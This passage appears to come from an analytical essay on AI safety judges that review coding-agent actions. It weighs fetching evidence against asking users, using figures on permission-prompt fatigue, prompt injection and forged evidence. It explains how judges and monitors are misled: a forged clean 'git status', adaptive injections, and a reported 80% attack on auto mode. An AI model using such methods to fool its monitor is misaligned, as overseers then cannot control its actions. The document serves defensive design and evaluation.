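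These results don't show whether asking helps. An Ask ends the session in both training and testing, so nobody answers the question. The scoring counts an Ask as a block if the judge rates the risk at 50 or more out of 100, and otherwise as an approval. Gu and colleagues don't report results for a judge without Ask. Their closest comparison is a judge trained with a simpler reward that treats Ask and Stop alike. Replacing that reward with the staged one raised the share of unsafe sessions in which the judge issued a Stop from 62.9% to 71.7%, but the judge's score for distinguishing unsafe sessions from safe ones barely changed, from 41.0 to 41.2 out of 100. To measure the value of asking, they would have to let users answer and then let the agent continue.

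### When in a task an answer still helps

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer changes as a task proceeds. They removed a necessary detail from agents' task instructions, then supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of steps. The agents couldn't ask questions, so the results don't depend on whether they noticed that a detail was missing. The study covers more than 6,000 runs and 84 incomplete tasks from three benchmarks.

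The clearest results come from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with external tools. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Missing detail | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Complete from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the user wants produced | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
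| Which data to use | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |

Learning the goal 10% of the way through the task helped almost as much as learning it at the start, but most of the benefit was gone by 30%. Gulati and colleagues say that information about the data remains useful until about halfway, but the evidence is thin, since the gain at 30% and 50% is about one case in 28. In their results on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repair tasks, learning the goal at 90% still raised the success rate from 0.46 to 0.71. This contradicts their claim that any answer after the midpoint leaves the agent worse off than no answer.

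In a further 300 sessions, three models from late 2025 could ask the user questions at any point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through. Both points are usually too late for questions about the goal.

Ben's answer can save his edits at any time before the reset runs, but not afterwards. For a safety judge, then, the value of asking disappears all at once, rather than declining gradually as it does for an assistant that has been building the wrong thing. Asking early can also save work. If the agent asks at the outset whether it may discard local changes, it can choose another method instead of proposing the reset. But if the agent turns out not to need a reset, the early question interrupts Ben for nothing. Asking when the reset appears in the agent's plan is often a reasonable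 compromise.

### How users answer permission prompts

According to Anthropic, users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, compared with 93% in its earlier account. By contrast, they reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval.

If 97% of commands are harmless, a careful user should approve 97% of them, so a high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out what users miss, Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. In each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, and about 5% after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%, regardless of session length.

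Anthropic has an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify making auto mode the default. The testers were working in a test environment, not on their own code, so they had less reason to read the prompts, and real users may do better. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose the moment for each tester, so fatigue or differences between testers may explain part of the fall from 17% to 5%. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these problems to easily explain, but the rate for a developer like Ben could be well above 13.6%.

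The study also shows that this kind of question would complement the classifier poorly. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands the classifier allowed, about 5%, so asking them about everything it allowed would have caught very little. Asking them to confirm its blocks would have done harm, because they approved 800 of the 937 commands it blocked.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. In sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review, a model looked for serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. It found such harm in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users who choose manual approval may do different work, and the percentages apply only to flagged sessions.

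### What an approval is worth

We can use these figures to roughly estimate the value of asking the user about the hard reset. The sensitivity is 0.136, the share of testers who refused the dangerous command. If nearly all prompts concern harmless commands, the specificity is close to the approval rate of 0.97. The base rate and the losses are as before, so the judge should block when the probability of harm is above 0.99%. The table compares different sensitivities, and the 90% sensitivity for an attentive user is invented.

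| User | Harmful resets refused | Probability of harm after approval | Average loss if the judge obeys the answer | Value of the question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 90% | 0.2% | 1.15 minutes | 3.75 minutes |
| Like the testers early on | 17% | 1.7% | 8.45 minutes | 0 |
| Like the average tester | 13.6% | 1.8% | 8.79 minutes | 0 |
| Like the testers after 50 prompts | 5% | 2.0% | 9.65 minutes | 0 |

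An approval from a user like the average tester lowers the probability of harm only from 2% to 1.8%. That is still above the threshold, so the judge should block the reset whether or not the user approves, and asking has no value. If the user's answer decided the outcome, as it does with a permission prompt, the average loss would be 8.79 minutes, compared with 4.9 minutes for blocking without asking. At this base rate, asking has value only if users refuse more than about 52% of harmful resets.

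The question could have some value at a lower base rate, because even a weak answer can change a close decision. But for these losses, an answer from the average tester is never worth more than about half a minute, and after 50 prompts the maximum falls to six seconds. Reading the prompt and replying would often take longer than that.

Asking an attentive user is nearly as good as having perfect information. If the question takes a minute of the user's time, asking is worthwhile when the probability of harm is between about 0.3% and 7%. At 2%, it saves a net 2.75 minutes. Whether to ask therefore depends more on whether the user reads the question than on how the judge calculates.

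### Each question makes the next one weaker

If users become less attentive as prompts accumulate, the harm from asking a question includes more than the time it takes to answer. The testers' refusal rate fell by about 12 percentage points over 50 prompts, or 0.24 points per prompt. Suppose prompts reduce an attentive user's sensitivity at the same rate. For the reset, a one-point fall in sensitivity means a loss of 0.1 minutes on every later question. One more prompt therefore means a loss of 0.024 minutes on each of them, or 1.2 minutes in total if 50 similar questions are still to come.

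The reset question is still worth asking, though its net value falls from 2.75 minutes to 1.55. Many other questions are not. In the earlier example, perfect information about installing a package that the project already lists was worth at most 0.06 minutes. If the judge asked about it, the lost attention alone would amount to 20 times that. The judge should save its questions for the few actions where an answer is likely to matter, even if each unnecessary question takes the user only a second.

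Like the Codex users who wrote broad rules, many Claude Code users avoid being asked. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without asking. Nearly all of them had allowed either every shell command or every program in a language such as Python. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. In those sessions, the user's sensitivity is zero because the user is never asked.

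### Whether a specific question gets a better answer

The judge could ask Ben, "Allow `git reset --hard origin/main`?" Or it could run `git status` first and ask, "This will permanently delete your changes to these four files. Do you want to lose them?" With the second question, Ben doesn't have to work out the consequence from the command. The judge would also ask it only when there are changes to lose, so Anna would never receive it.

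The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people don't approve everything a coding agent proposes. A plan is written in ordinary language, describes something the user cares about, and appears less often than a permission prompt. But we can't infer much about danger from this rate, since users may reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and plans probably need changes more often than single commands do. The rate shows that many users read plans, but it doesn't show that they would notice a harmful step in one.

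A specific question could also become routine. If Ben often throws away failed experiments, he will say yes to the question about his four files many times, and may eventually say yes when he wants to keep them. Asking rarely would protect him most, and the wording would help only as long as he reads it. Anthropic could test this with its own study design, though the testers would need to have their own work at risk. Half of them would get a prompt that states the consequence, and Anthropic would compare how often the two groups refuse after 50 routine prompts.

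Auto mode already keeps questions rare. A blocked agent may ask the user for approval, and after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. Users see these prompts after a period without any, so they may read them more carefully than the testers did. If they don't, the fallback leaves decisions to users, who are less reliable than the classifier, just after the classifier has repeatedly blocked the agent.

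For a few actions, a developer can require more than a click. For example, users who want to send private data to outside parties must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. This takes longer than answering a prompt, but users are much less likely to do it by reflex. Anthropic also still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Such changes are rare enough for a user to review each one carefully, and missing a problem is serious enough to justify the time.

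## When the evidence can be forged or can attack the judge

An attacker can mislead a judge deliberately, whereas stale records and tired users do so by accident. An attacker can also make reading the evidence harmful in itself, a risk the judge avoids if it rules without fetching. The condition for fetching therefore needs extra terms for these risks. Developers can keep those terms small in several ways, each of which gives up some information or usefulness.

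### Four kinds of added harm

A fetch can do harm in four ways:

- The evidence may be false. Someone has forged a record, for example of a backup that doesn't exist, and the judge reasons correctly from a false premise.
- The text may contain instructions aimed at the judge. If the prompt injection works, the judge follows the attacker's instructions instead of its own rules.
- The query may disclose private data. To ask an outside service about a customer's file, the judge may have to send the customer's name.
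- The content may cause delay. A very long or confusing record can keep the judge reading until it runs out of time.

*Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) makes a similar distinction between prompt injection and data injection. The distinction matters because a filter that looks for planted instructions can miss a false claim. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) give the example of an email that asks for a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. The email is dangerous only if that claim is false, and the wording doesn't show whether it is.

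Two widely used injection detectors were tested on 8,400 emails, half of which claimed an authority that the user had not granted. The detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They were built to find planted instructions, so the result mainly shows that false evidence needs a different defence.

### What forgery does to the value of a fetch

Few people would go to the trouble of destroying Ben's edits, but the calculation is the same for a production database. Suppose that an attacker, or the agent itself, makes the evidence look clean in half of all harmful cases. The fetch used to catch 95% of harmful resets, and its sensitivity now falls to 0.475. If the judge still trusts the result, its expected loss is

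0.02 × 0.525 × 500 + 0.98 × 0.10 × 5 = 5.74 minutes

Blocking every reset without looking has an expected loss of 4.90 minutes. Looking first therefore raises the expected loss by 0.84 minutes per proposal, even if looking takes no time. The table gives losses and values, in minutes, for other rates of forgery.

| Harmful cases with forged evidence | Probability of harm after "no danger" | Loss if the judge trusts the result | Value to a judge that trusts it | Value to a judge that knows the forgery rate |
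|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11% | 0.99 | 3.91 | 3.91 |
| 20% | 0.54% | 2.89 | 2.01 | 2.01 |
| 40% | 0.97% | 4.79 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50% | 1.18% | 5.74 | −0.84 | 0 |
| All | 2.2% | 10.49 | −5.59 | 0 |

The break-even share is about 41%, or about 31% if the fetch takes a minute. Forgery also narrows the range of p in which a one-minute fetch is worthwhile, from 0.3% to 11.9% without forgery to between 0.63% and 1.3% when half of the harmful cases are forged.

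The last column never falls below zero. At a forgery rate of 50%, a judge using the correct rate still blocks after a clean result, so the fetch is worth nothing. The loss of 0.84 minutes comes from the judge's wrong model of its source, as with any overestimate of a fetch's sensitivity. Forgery is therefore no exception to Good's theorem.

The judge must be free to disregard what it reads, though. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, proves a version of this for a cautious decision maker who considers a set of possible probabilities and chooses by the worst expected result. Free information can hurt such a person only if they have to act on what it shows. A program written to allow every reset after a clean result does have to act on it, and at a forgery rate of 50% the fetch is worth −0.84 minutes to that program. Fixing the verdicts in code before the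 fetch stops the model from changing them afterward, but the developer must allow for forgery when choosing them.

Planted instructions can remove this freedom entirely, like the worm in Skyrms's example. Even a judge that knew exactly how often they occurred would have to allow for them when deciding whether to look.

Attackers also respond to what the judge does. According to *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014), better information cannot hurt a decision maker facing nature, but it can hurt a player facing other players. Suppose the judge stops blocking every reset and starts ruling on fetched evidence, which saves 3,910 minutes per 1,000 proposals when none of the evidence is forged. If this attracts attackers who submit harmful resets with forged evidence, each successful attack loses 500 minutes, so eight per 1,000 proposals would more than cancel the saving. If the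 judge noticed, it could go back to blocking and lose only the benefit of the fetch, but if it noticed late, it would already have let attacks through.

Developers can seldom measure the share of forgeries, so Iskandar advises reporting the whole range of values that the evidence allows. If the share could be anything from zero to a half, the fetch is worth between 3.91 minutes and nothing, and whether it justifies a minute's delay depends on an assumption the developer can't check. A developer who wanted to minimize the worst expected loss would block without fetching, since that loss is 4.90 minutes for blocking and 5.74 for trusting the fetched result.

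### Accuracy under attack

Developers usually measure a judge or a fetch on ordinary cases, including accidents, rather than on cases chosen to defeat it. Suppose a check catches every kind of harmful reset except one, which makes up 5% of accidents. Its measured sensitivity is 95%, but its sensitivity is zero against an attacker who always uses that one kind.

An attacker can also try again, so limits on retries matter. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting past the judge, at least one of ten attempts would succeed in 40% of cases, and at least one of three in 14%. In practice, the attempts aren't independent, because an attacker can learn from each failure. According to OpenAI, Codex ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews.

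Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) argues that many researchers test their defences against attacks fixed in advance, while a real attacker who knows the defence will optimise against it. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for agents with several common defences, using the most successful attack on each. On a small Qwen model, the average success rate was 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for attacks that the attacker could revise. Over two models, the average gap was 15.8 percentage points. Part of this gap may come from the choice of cases, since the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases and the revised ones on a subset of 40 that they describe as vulnerable.

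Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian found a much larger gap for an email assistant. It took an unauthorised action in 0.67% of cases when the emails came from a prepared set, and in 96.7% of 150 scenarios when another model wrote emails to attack it and could revise them. The attacking model's first email succeeded in 61.4% of cases, so most of the rise came from targeting this assistant rather than from repeated attempts. A judge has a narrower task and may be harder to mislead, so these percentages don't carry over to judges.

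OpenAI's own results for a deployed judge show a similar contrast. Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex's reviewer correctly denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt injection cases involving untrusted code, stolen secrets or uploads to outside parties. The rate was 90.2% with destructive deletions and data tampering included, though the researchers consider most of the additional misses too minor to block. But people and automated systems deliberately looking for weaknesses found cases where the reviewer could be misled into approving commands the user had not approved. The researchers don't expect this kind of judge to ever offer a firm guarantee.

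### The full condition for fetching

The judge should fetch a fact if

V > c + w + aH + dD

Here V is the value of the fetch, calculated with its sensitivity and specificity when some of the evidence is forged. The cost of an ordinary fetch is c, as before, and w is the average extra delay the content causes. Planted instructions take over the judge with probability a, causing an average extra loss of H. The query discloses private data with probability d, causing a loss of D.

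For the reset, V is 3.91 minutes without forgery. A one-minute fetch leaves 2.91 minutes to cover everything else. If a takeover leads the judge to allow a reset that destroys 500 minutes of work, the fetch is no longer worthwhile once takeovers happen in more than about one fetch in 170. If the takeover would also lead the judge to approve sending out the company's source code, at a loss of 50,000 minutes, the limit is about one in 17,000. For a disclosure that loses 10,000 minutes, the limit is about one in 3,400. Each limit assumes the other harms are absent. If 20% of harmful cases have forged evidence, only 1.01 minutes remain after the fetch, and the limit for the 500-minute takeover falls to about one in 500.

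The delay term is easier to control. A developer can cap the time the judge spends and the amount of text it reads, and block the action when the judge reaches either cap. Someone who can plant long content can then force false alarms, but the loss is limited to the waiting time and the value the fetch would have had.

No one can estimate a chance of one in 17,000 from a few hundred tests, especially when attackers adapt. A design that makes a term zero is therefore better than one that reduces it by an unknown amount. Running `git status` locally sends nothing to an outside service, so d is zero. If software then reduces the output to a yes or no, the judge reads no text that an attacker could have written, so a is zero too. Looking up an unfamiliar address on the web has neither advantage. The judge can often answer the same question from the organisation's stored list of trusted domains,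 without sending a query.

### Withholding what the agent has read

Anthropic withholds tool results from auto mode's classifier and describes this as its primary defence against prompt injection at that layer. A judge that never reads web pages, files or other outside content can't follow instructions hidden there. Anthropic also says the classifier rarely needs the results. If an agent is about to send passwords to an outside address, the classifier can block this without knowing what led to it.

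Without the tool results, the classifier can't tell where a piece of data came from, such as the job name "abc123". The loss may be modest for this classifier, which did worse when it also received the tool results and the agent's messages. A judge that used the results better would lose more by not receiving them.

Keeping the judge from seeing what the agent read also makes it less likely that the two fail together. Suppose a planted text misleads the agent one time in ten and would mislead a judge that read it equally often. If the failures were independent, both would happen one time in a hundred. But the agent and the judge are both language models reading the same words, so a text that misleads one may well mislead the other, and the joint rate could be close to one in ten. A judge that sees only the resulting action would have to misjudge the action itself to fail.

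The agent still reads the hostile text, so Anthropic adds a separate probe that scans tool results before the agent reads them. When a result looks like an attempt to take control of the agent, the probe adds a warning to what the agent reads. An attack then has to get past the probe and lead the agent to propose an action that the classifier accepts.

This protection depends on keeping untrusted text out of the inputs the judge trusts. When an agent delegates part of a task to a second agent, the first agent's instruction appears in place of the user's message, so everything in it looks authorised. Anthropic therefore runs the classifier on the instruction before delegation, while it is still recognisable as the agent's choice. The classifier also reviews the second agent's actions before the results go back.

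Refusing all outside evidence can also cause false alarms. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian point out that a system that ignores every claim in an email will ignore a genuine approval from the department head. These false alarms can be numerous if legitimate approvals usually arrive by email.

### Read-only access and protected sources

A judge can investigate with read-only access, as OpenAI specifies for the checks Codex's reviewer runs. This applies the principle of least privilege, under which each part of a system has only the powers it needs. *Prompt Flow Integrity* observes that agents usually break this principle because they can call any tool at any time, even when an attacker may be controlling them.

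Read-only access lowers H, the loss from a takeover, because a captured judge can't delete or change anything itself. It doesn't lower the chance of a takeover, and a captured judge can still allow the attacker's action, which is usually what the attacker wants. It doesn't prevent disclosure either, since a request to read from an outside service also sends information to that service. The judge also loses some useful checks, such as running a script in a disposable copy of the project to see what it does.

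The judge is less likely to rely on forged evidence if it reads from sources the agent can't change. It's best if the outsiders whose content the agent reads can't change them either. To find out whether a repository is public, the judge can query the hosting service instead of relying on a description in the project's files. To find out whether a user approved a payment, it can check the company's approval system instead of an email that mentions the approval.

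A proof by Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian shows why such sources matter. They consider a situation in which an action is appropriate and another that an attacker has made look the same. If no available check can distinguish them, any policy must treat both alike, as with Anna's and Ben's identical transcripts. A protected record can separate them, but each record covers only some claims, and attackers can move to claims that no record covers. The proof doesn't show that such pairs of situations exist in every application, so a narrow task with good records might avoid them.

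For the hard reset, the judge has no fully protected source of evidence, because the only complete record of Ben's edits is the working folder, which the agent can write to. Claude Code's own `git status` check prevents some wrong answers, but it can't show what the folder contained before the agent changed it.

### Facts in a fixed form

A developer can also restrict the form in which a fact reaches the judge. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) splits an agent into a part that reads untrusted content and a privileged part that chooses actions. The two parts can exchange only certain types of data, such as whole numbers, decimal numbers and yes-or-no values, which cannot carry an instruction because they contain no free text.

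For the reset, software could tell the judge only whether there are staged, modified or untracked files, and how many of each. The judge would learn that Ben has four modified files but not their names. Without the names, it couldn't tell whether the files were temporary output or a week's work. More of its blocks would be false alarms, so V would fall, but a would be zero.

Ordinary software can produce these answers from `git status`. Reading other records, such as a long email thread, requires a language model. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes the dual LLM pattern, in which a quarantined model without tools reads the untrusted text. The quarantined model can store its answer in a variable that the privileged model passes on without reading. This works well when an agent only has to send a message to an address found in a document. It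 helps a judge less, because the judge usually needs the fact itself to rule. The quarantined model must therefore give the judge an answer in a safe form.

*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) lets a separate reader return a yes or no, a number within set limits, a date or an option from a list. Some facts, such as a project contributor's full name, don't fit any of these formats. If the agent can't complete its task without such a fact, the reader may answer in free text, but the user sees the question, the source and the proposed answer, and must approve, edit or reject it. Requiring user review brings back the problem of tired users, so this approach is suitable only if free-text answers are rare.

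A fixed form keeps instructions out, but planted text can still mislead the reader into answering "no" when the truth is "yes", and the privileged model can't detect this from the answer. The harm is limited, however. In the worst row of the forgery table, where an attacker controls the answer in every harmful case, a judge that trusts the answer loses 10.49 minutes per proposal. An answer in this form also can't make the judge approve something else or reveal what it has read.

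### Tracking where data came from

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, extends the dual LLM pattern to whole tasks. A planning model reads only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. When the program needs information from untrusted text, a quarantined model extracts it. The software that runs the program attaches labels to every value. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), these labels record where the value came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software checks the labels against a security policy.

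The labels record where data came from and who may read it. A judge could use them to learn that the name "abc123" came from a query for the user's own jobs, without seeing the rest of the result. If a judge's own query contained a customer's name, the same software could block the query from going to a service not permitted to read that name. The judge would then have to rule without the fact or find it elsewhere.

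Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, measured how much the design reduces usefulness. They gave 112 professional tasks to teams of agents, using five language models in turn. When each agent used CaMeL, the share of tasks completed fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. One difficulty is that the planning model must write its program before any tool returns a result. *Twin Agent* (2026) notes that such designs are less suitable for long software projects, where an agent must repeatedly inspect results and revise its approach.

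In a separate set of tests, CaMeL reduced the average success rate of prompt injections from 12.9% to 0.2%. In every attack that still succeeded, one agent had put untrusted text in another agent's instructions. This resembles the delegation problem that Anthropic's handoff checks address. When Peters-Gill and colleagues made the agents send such text through a separate channel, no attack succeeded. But the attacks were fairly weak, since none succeeded against GPT-5.5 even without CaMeL. The researchers also left the security policies empty, so their results don't measure protection against disclosure.

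These were agents doing complete tasks. A judge's program could be much shorter, such as "run `git status`, allow if it finds nothing, otherwise block", so it would probably lose less from having to plan in advance. But CaMeL would not protect this program from a forged result. Peters-Gill and colleagues explain that untrusted data can't add new steps to a plan, but can determine which planned branch the program takes. One branch here allows the reset, so an attacker only needs to forge a clean result.

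### The Trajectory Labs test

Anthropic commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test complete coding agents against prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios, which it withheld from Anthropic, and ran each ten times. Outside the test, a successful attack would have done irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or committing fraud. The table gives the results for the versions of Claude Code and Codex available on July 17, 2026.

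| Models | Successful attacks without a judge | Successful attacks with a judge |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 | 0.09% on average | 0%, in auto mode |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83%, with auto-review |

These results don't show whether auto mode or Codex has the safer judge, because the underlying models differed so much without one. GPT-5.6 Sol allowed 137 successful attacks in 720 attempts without a judge and 42 with auto-review, so Codex's protection appears to have prevented about 95. If the 0.09% covers the same three Claude models, they allowed only two successes in 2,160 attempts without a judge, so auto mode could have prevented at most two. We can't tell what its classifier would have done with the other attacks.

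The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of the judges. Auto mode includes the probe that warns the agent about suspicious content. The figure without a judge comes from Codex's Full Access mode, which removes the sandbox as well as the reviewer, so the sandbox may account for some of the improvement. Trajectory Labs used the same browser tools for both products and did not test the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions. OpenAI had also released a new version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

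Zero successes in 720 attempts is good evidence that the attacks in these particular scenarios rarely work. If the attempts were independent, the true success rate would probably be below about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are much alike, and if we count each scenario as a single trial, the limit is about 4%. The attacks were also not adapted to auto mode, because Trajectory Labs had optimised them against an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7. The following month, the software developer Simon Willison reported a security researcher's claim to have found an attack on auto mode that works 80% of the time (*Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*, 2026).

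To compare the judges, a tester would have to give both the same proposed actions from the same agent, including harmful ones caused by successful injections. Each judge should receive its usual information, and the tester should count both the harmful actions each judge misses and its false alarms on harmless ones. A second round would let attackers adapt to each judge. Running that round with and without the judge's ability to fetch facts would show whether the extra information is worth the added exposure to attack.

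## Several fetches in sequence and when to stop

A judge can often check several sources, such as `git status`, the shell history, a backup log and the user. After each result it can rule or fetch again, and the result may change which source is worth trying next. So it has to decide where to look first, what to do after each possible result, and when to stop.

### The one-step rule

The simplest plan is to treat every fetch as if it were the last. The judge works out the value of each available fetch minus the burden of making it, makes the fetch with the highest net value, updates the probability of harm and starts again. It rules when no fetch has a positive net value. Dong and colleagues' procedure for choosing questions works this way.

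Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton (1991), in *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information*, point out that this rule values each fetch on the assumption that a verdict will follow immediately, but then allows more fetches. The contradiction may not matter much in practice. They cite a 1968 study in which the rule did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. But the rule can stop too early, because two observations may be worth making together when neither is worth making alone.

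### Two facts that matter only together

Suppose the disk is full and an agent proposes to delete a folder of results. The deletion is harmful only if there is no backup and a colleague still needs the files. These two conditions are independent, and each has probability one half. A miss loses the 10 minutes it takes to regenerate the files, and a false alarm loses 15 minutes because another job is waiting for the space.

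The probability of harm is 25%, below the blocking threshold of 15/25, or 60%, so the judge should allow the deletion, at an expected loss of 2.5 minutes. If it first checks for a backup and finds one, the deletion is harmless. If it finds none, the probability of harm rises to 50%, which is still below 60%. The judge allows the deletion either way, so the check is worth nothing. The same is true of asking the colleague. A judge following the one-step rule therefore makes neither fetch, however little time they take.

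Together, the two facts settle the question and are worth the full 2.5 minutes. The judge needs the second fact only if the first one holds, so it makes 1.5 fetches on average instead of 2. This plan is worthwhile if each fetch takes less than 1.67 minutes. Once the judge has found no backup, asking the colleague is worth 5 minutes on its own, and the judge would do it under the one-step rule. The rule fails because under it the judge stops before checking for a backup.

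The hot tub booking example from Zhou and colleagues has the same structure, since the booking is harmful only if the water is too hot and the client is pregnant. A judge that applied the one-step rule to such a booking might open neither page.

The one-step rule can also fail only partly. If a false alarm wasted 5 minutes instead of 15, the threshold would be 33%, and finding no backup would change the verdict to a block. The first check would be worth 1.25 minutes, so the rule would start fetching if a fetch took less time than that. It would still miss the cases where a fetch takes between 1.25 and 1.67 minutes.

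### Repeated evidence on one question

Several fetches can also check the same fact. In the hard reset example, a report of danger raised the probability of harm from 2% to 16.2%. If a second, equally accurate check found no danger, the probability would fall to 1.07%, still just above the 0.99% threshold for blocking. One more check therefore couldn't change the ruling and has no value, so the one-step rule blocks the reset.

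Two more checks could change the verdict, because two reports of no danger would lower the probability of danger to 0.06%. Suppose the judge makes a second check, and a third only if the second finds no danger. It makes 1.76 extra fetches on average, and its expected loss falls from 4.19 minutes to 1.00. Even after subtracting one minute for each extra fetch, it saves 1.43 minutes on average.

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test is the standard method for this kind of problem. The judge starts with the odds of harm and multiplies them by the likelihood ratio of each result. It allows the action once the odds fall below a lower limit, blocks it once they rise above an upper limit, and otherwise fetches again. Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average,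 whichever of the two hypotheses is true.

The limits depend on the losses and on how long a fetch takes. For a single one-minute fetch before the reset, the upper limit was 11.9%. If the judge can keep checking, the upper limit must be above 16.2%, because checking further at 16.2% saves time.

The theorem assumes that each observation is an independent draw with known error rates, a condition a judge can seldom meet. Running `git status` three times gives the same list three times, and if the first warning was false because Ben is happy to lose the files, the next two will be false as well. A judge that multiplied the likelihood ratios of these three checks would become very confident with evidence from only one. The extra checks have to fail for different reasons, as searching the editor's history and asking Ben probably would.

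Asking a language model the same question repeatedly is closer to Wald's setting, because its answers can vary. *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification* (2026) extends the approach to several models that differ in price and accuracy. The expected evidence needed under each hypothesis grows roughly with log(1/α), where α is the error rate the user will accept, and solving a small optimisation problem gives the cheapest mix of models that could supply that evidence. Repeated questioning can help when a model reasons poorly, but not when it lacks a fact.

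### Looking for any one of several things

Sometimes one successful fetch is enough for the judge to rule. For example, it can allow the reset if it finds a current copy of Ben's working folder anywhere. At a base rate of 2%, allowing the reset saves the 4.9 minutes that blocking would lose on average, ignoring the time Ben might need to restore his edits.

Martin Weitzman solved a general version of this problem in 1979. In his story, Pandora faces several closed boxes, each with a prize of unknown size and a known cost of opening. She opens as many as she likes and keeps the best prize. Weitzman gave each box a reservation value r, defined by

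E[max(prize − r, 0)] = cost of opening

Each box has a reservation value r. If Pandora already had a prize worth r, she would gain nothing on average by opening the box. She should open the boxes in descending order of r and stop when her best prize is worth more than the reservation value of every box still closed.

If a box contains either a fixed prize or nothing, its reservation value is the prize minus (cost / chance of success). The table shows this calculation for Ben's folder, with invented times and probabilities.

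| Where the judge looks | Time | Chance of a current copy | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The editor's local history | 0.1 minutes | 20% | 4.4 minutes |
| A cloud backup | 1 minute | 50% | 2.9 minutes |
| A colleague's computer | 2 minutes | 30% | −1.8 minutes |

The judge should search the editor's history first, although the cloud backup is more likely to have a copy. If both searches fail, it should block the reset without asking the colleague. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (2023) describes a more surprising case, in which a box should be opened second even though it has a higher average prize, a lower cost and less risk.

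Weitzman's rule is convenient because each reservation value depends only on its own box. According to *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), the rule assumes that the prizes are independent and that Pandora knows their probabilities. Both assumptions are doubtful for a judge. If the editor has no copy because Ben excluded the folder, the cloud backup may have excluded it too, so the first failure should lower the judge's estimate of the chance that the second search will succeed. *Weitzman's Rule for Pandora's Box with Correlations* (2023) adapts the rule by updating the probabilities and recalculating the reservation values after each opening.

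A more basic problem arises when facts matter in combination. Pandora keeps only the best prize, but a judge uses everything it has learned. In the full-disk example, neither fact had any value alone, so scoring each separately would rank both as useless. *A more general Pandora's rule?* (2015) investigates which other goals a rule of this kind can serve, and notes that Weitzman did not expect his own rule to extend to them.

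Combinations of facts need a different ordering rule. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) reviews research on the most efficient way to find out whether a logical condition is true. If an action is harmful only when every fact on a list holds, a single false fact shows that it is not harmful. The judge should start with the fact that has the lowest ratio of checking time to the chance of being false. Suppose the backup check takes 10 seconds, asking the colleague takes 60, and each fact has a 50% chance of being false. Checking the backup first takes an average of 40 seconds, and asking the colleague first takes 65.

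This order is optimal if the facts are independent and the judge must be certain before it rules. But a judge can often rule without being certain, and certainty may not be worth the resources needed to reach it. The judge should therefore still compare the value of the whole plan with the resources it would use.

### When there are many facts

No simple rule covers every case. *Optimal Value of Information in Graphical Models* (Krause and Guestrin, 2014) shows that computing the best selection of observations is manageable when the unknown facts form a chain, in which each depends directly only on its neighbours, like hourly readings from one temperature sensor. Beyond chains, the computation quickly becomes impractical.

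Even calculating the value of a given set of observations is hard. Krause and Guestrin prove this for "naive Bayes" models, where the observations are independent once we know whether the action is harmful. Multiplying likelihood ratios relies on the same assumption. The problem is as hard as counting the solutions to a logical puzzle, and even approximating the value to within any fixed factor is infeasible unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Choosing the best set is harder still in somewhat more general models.

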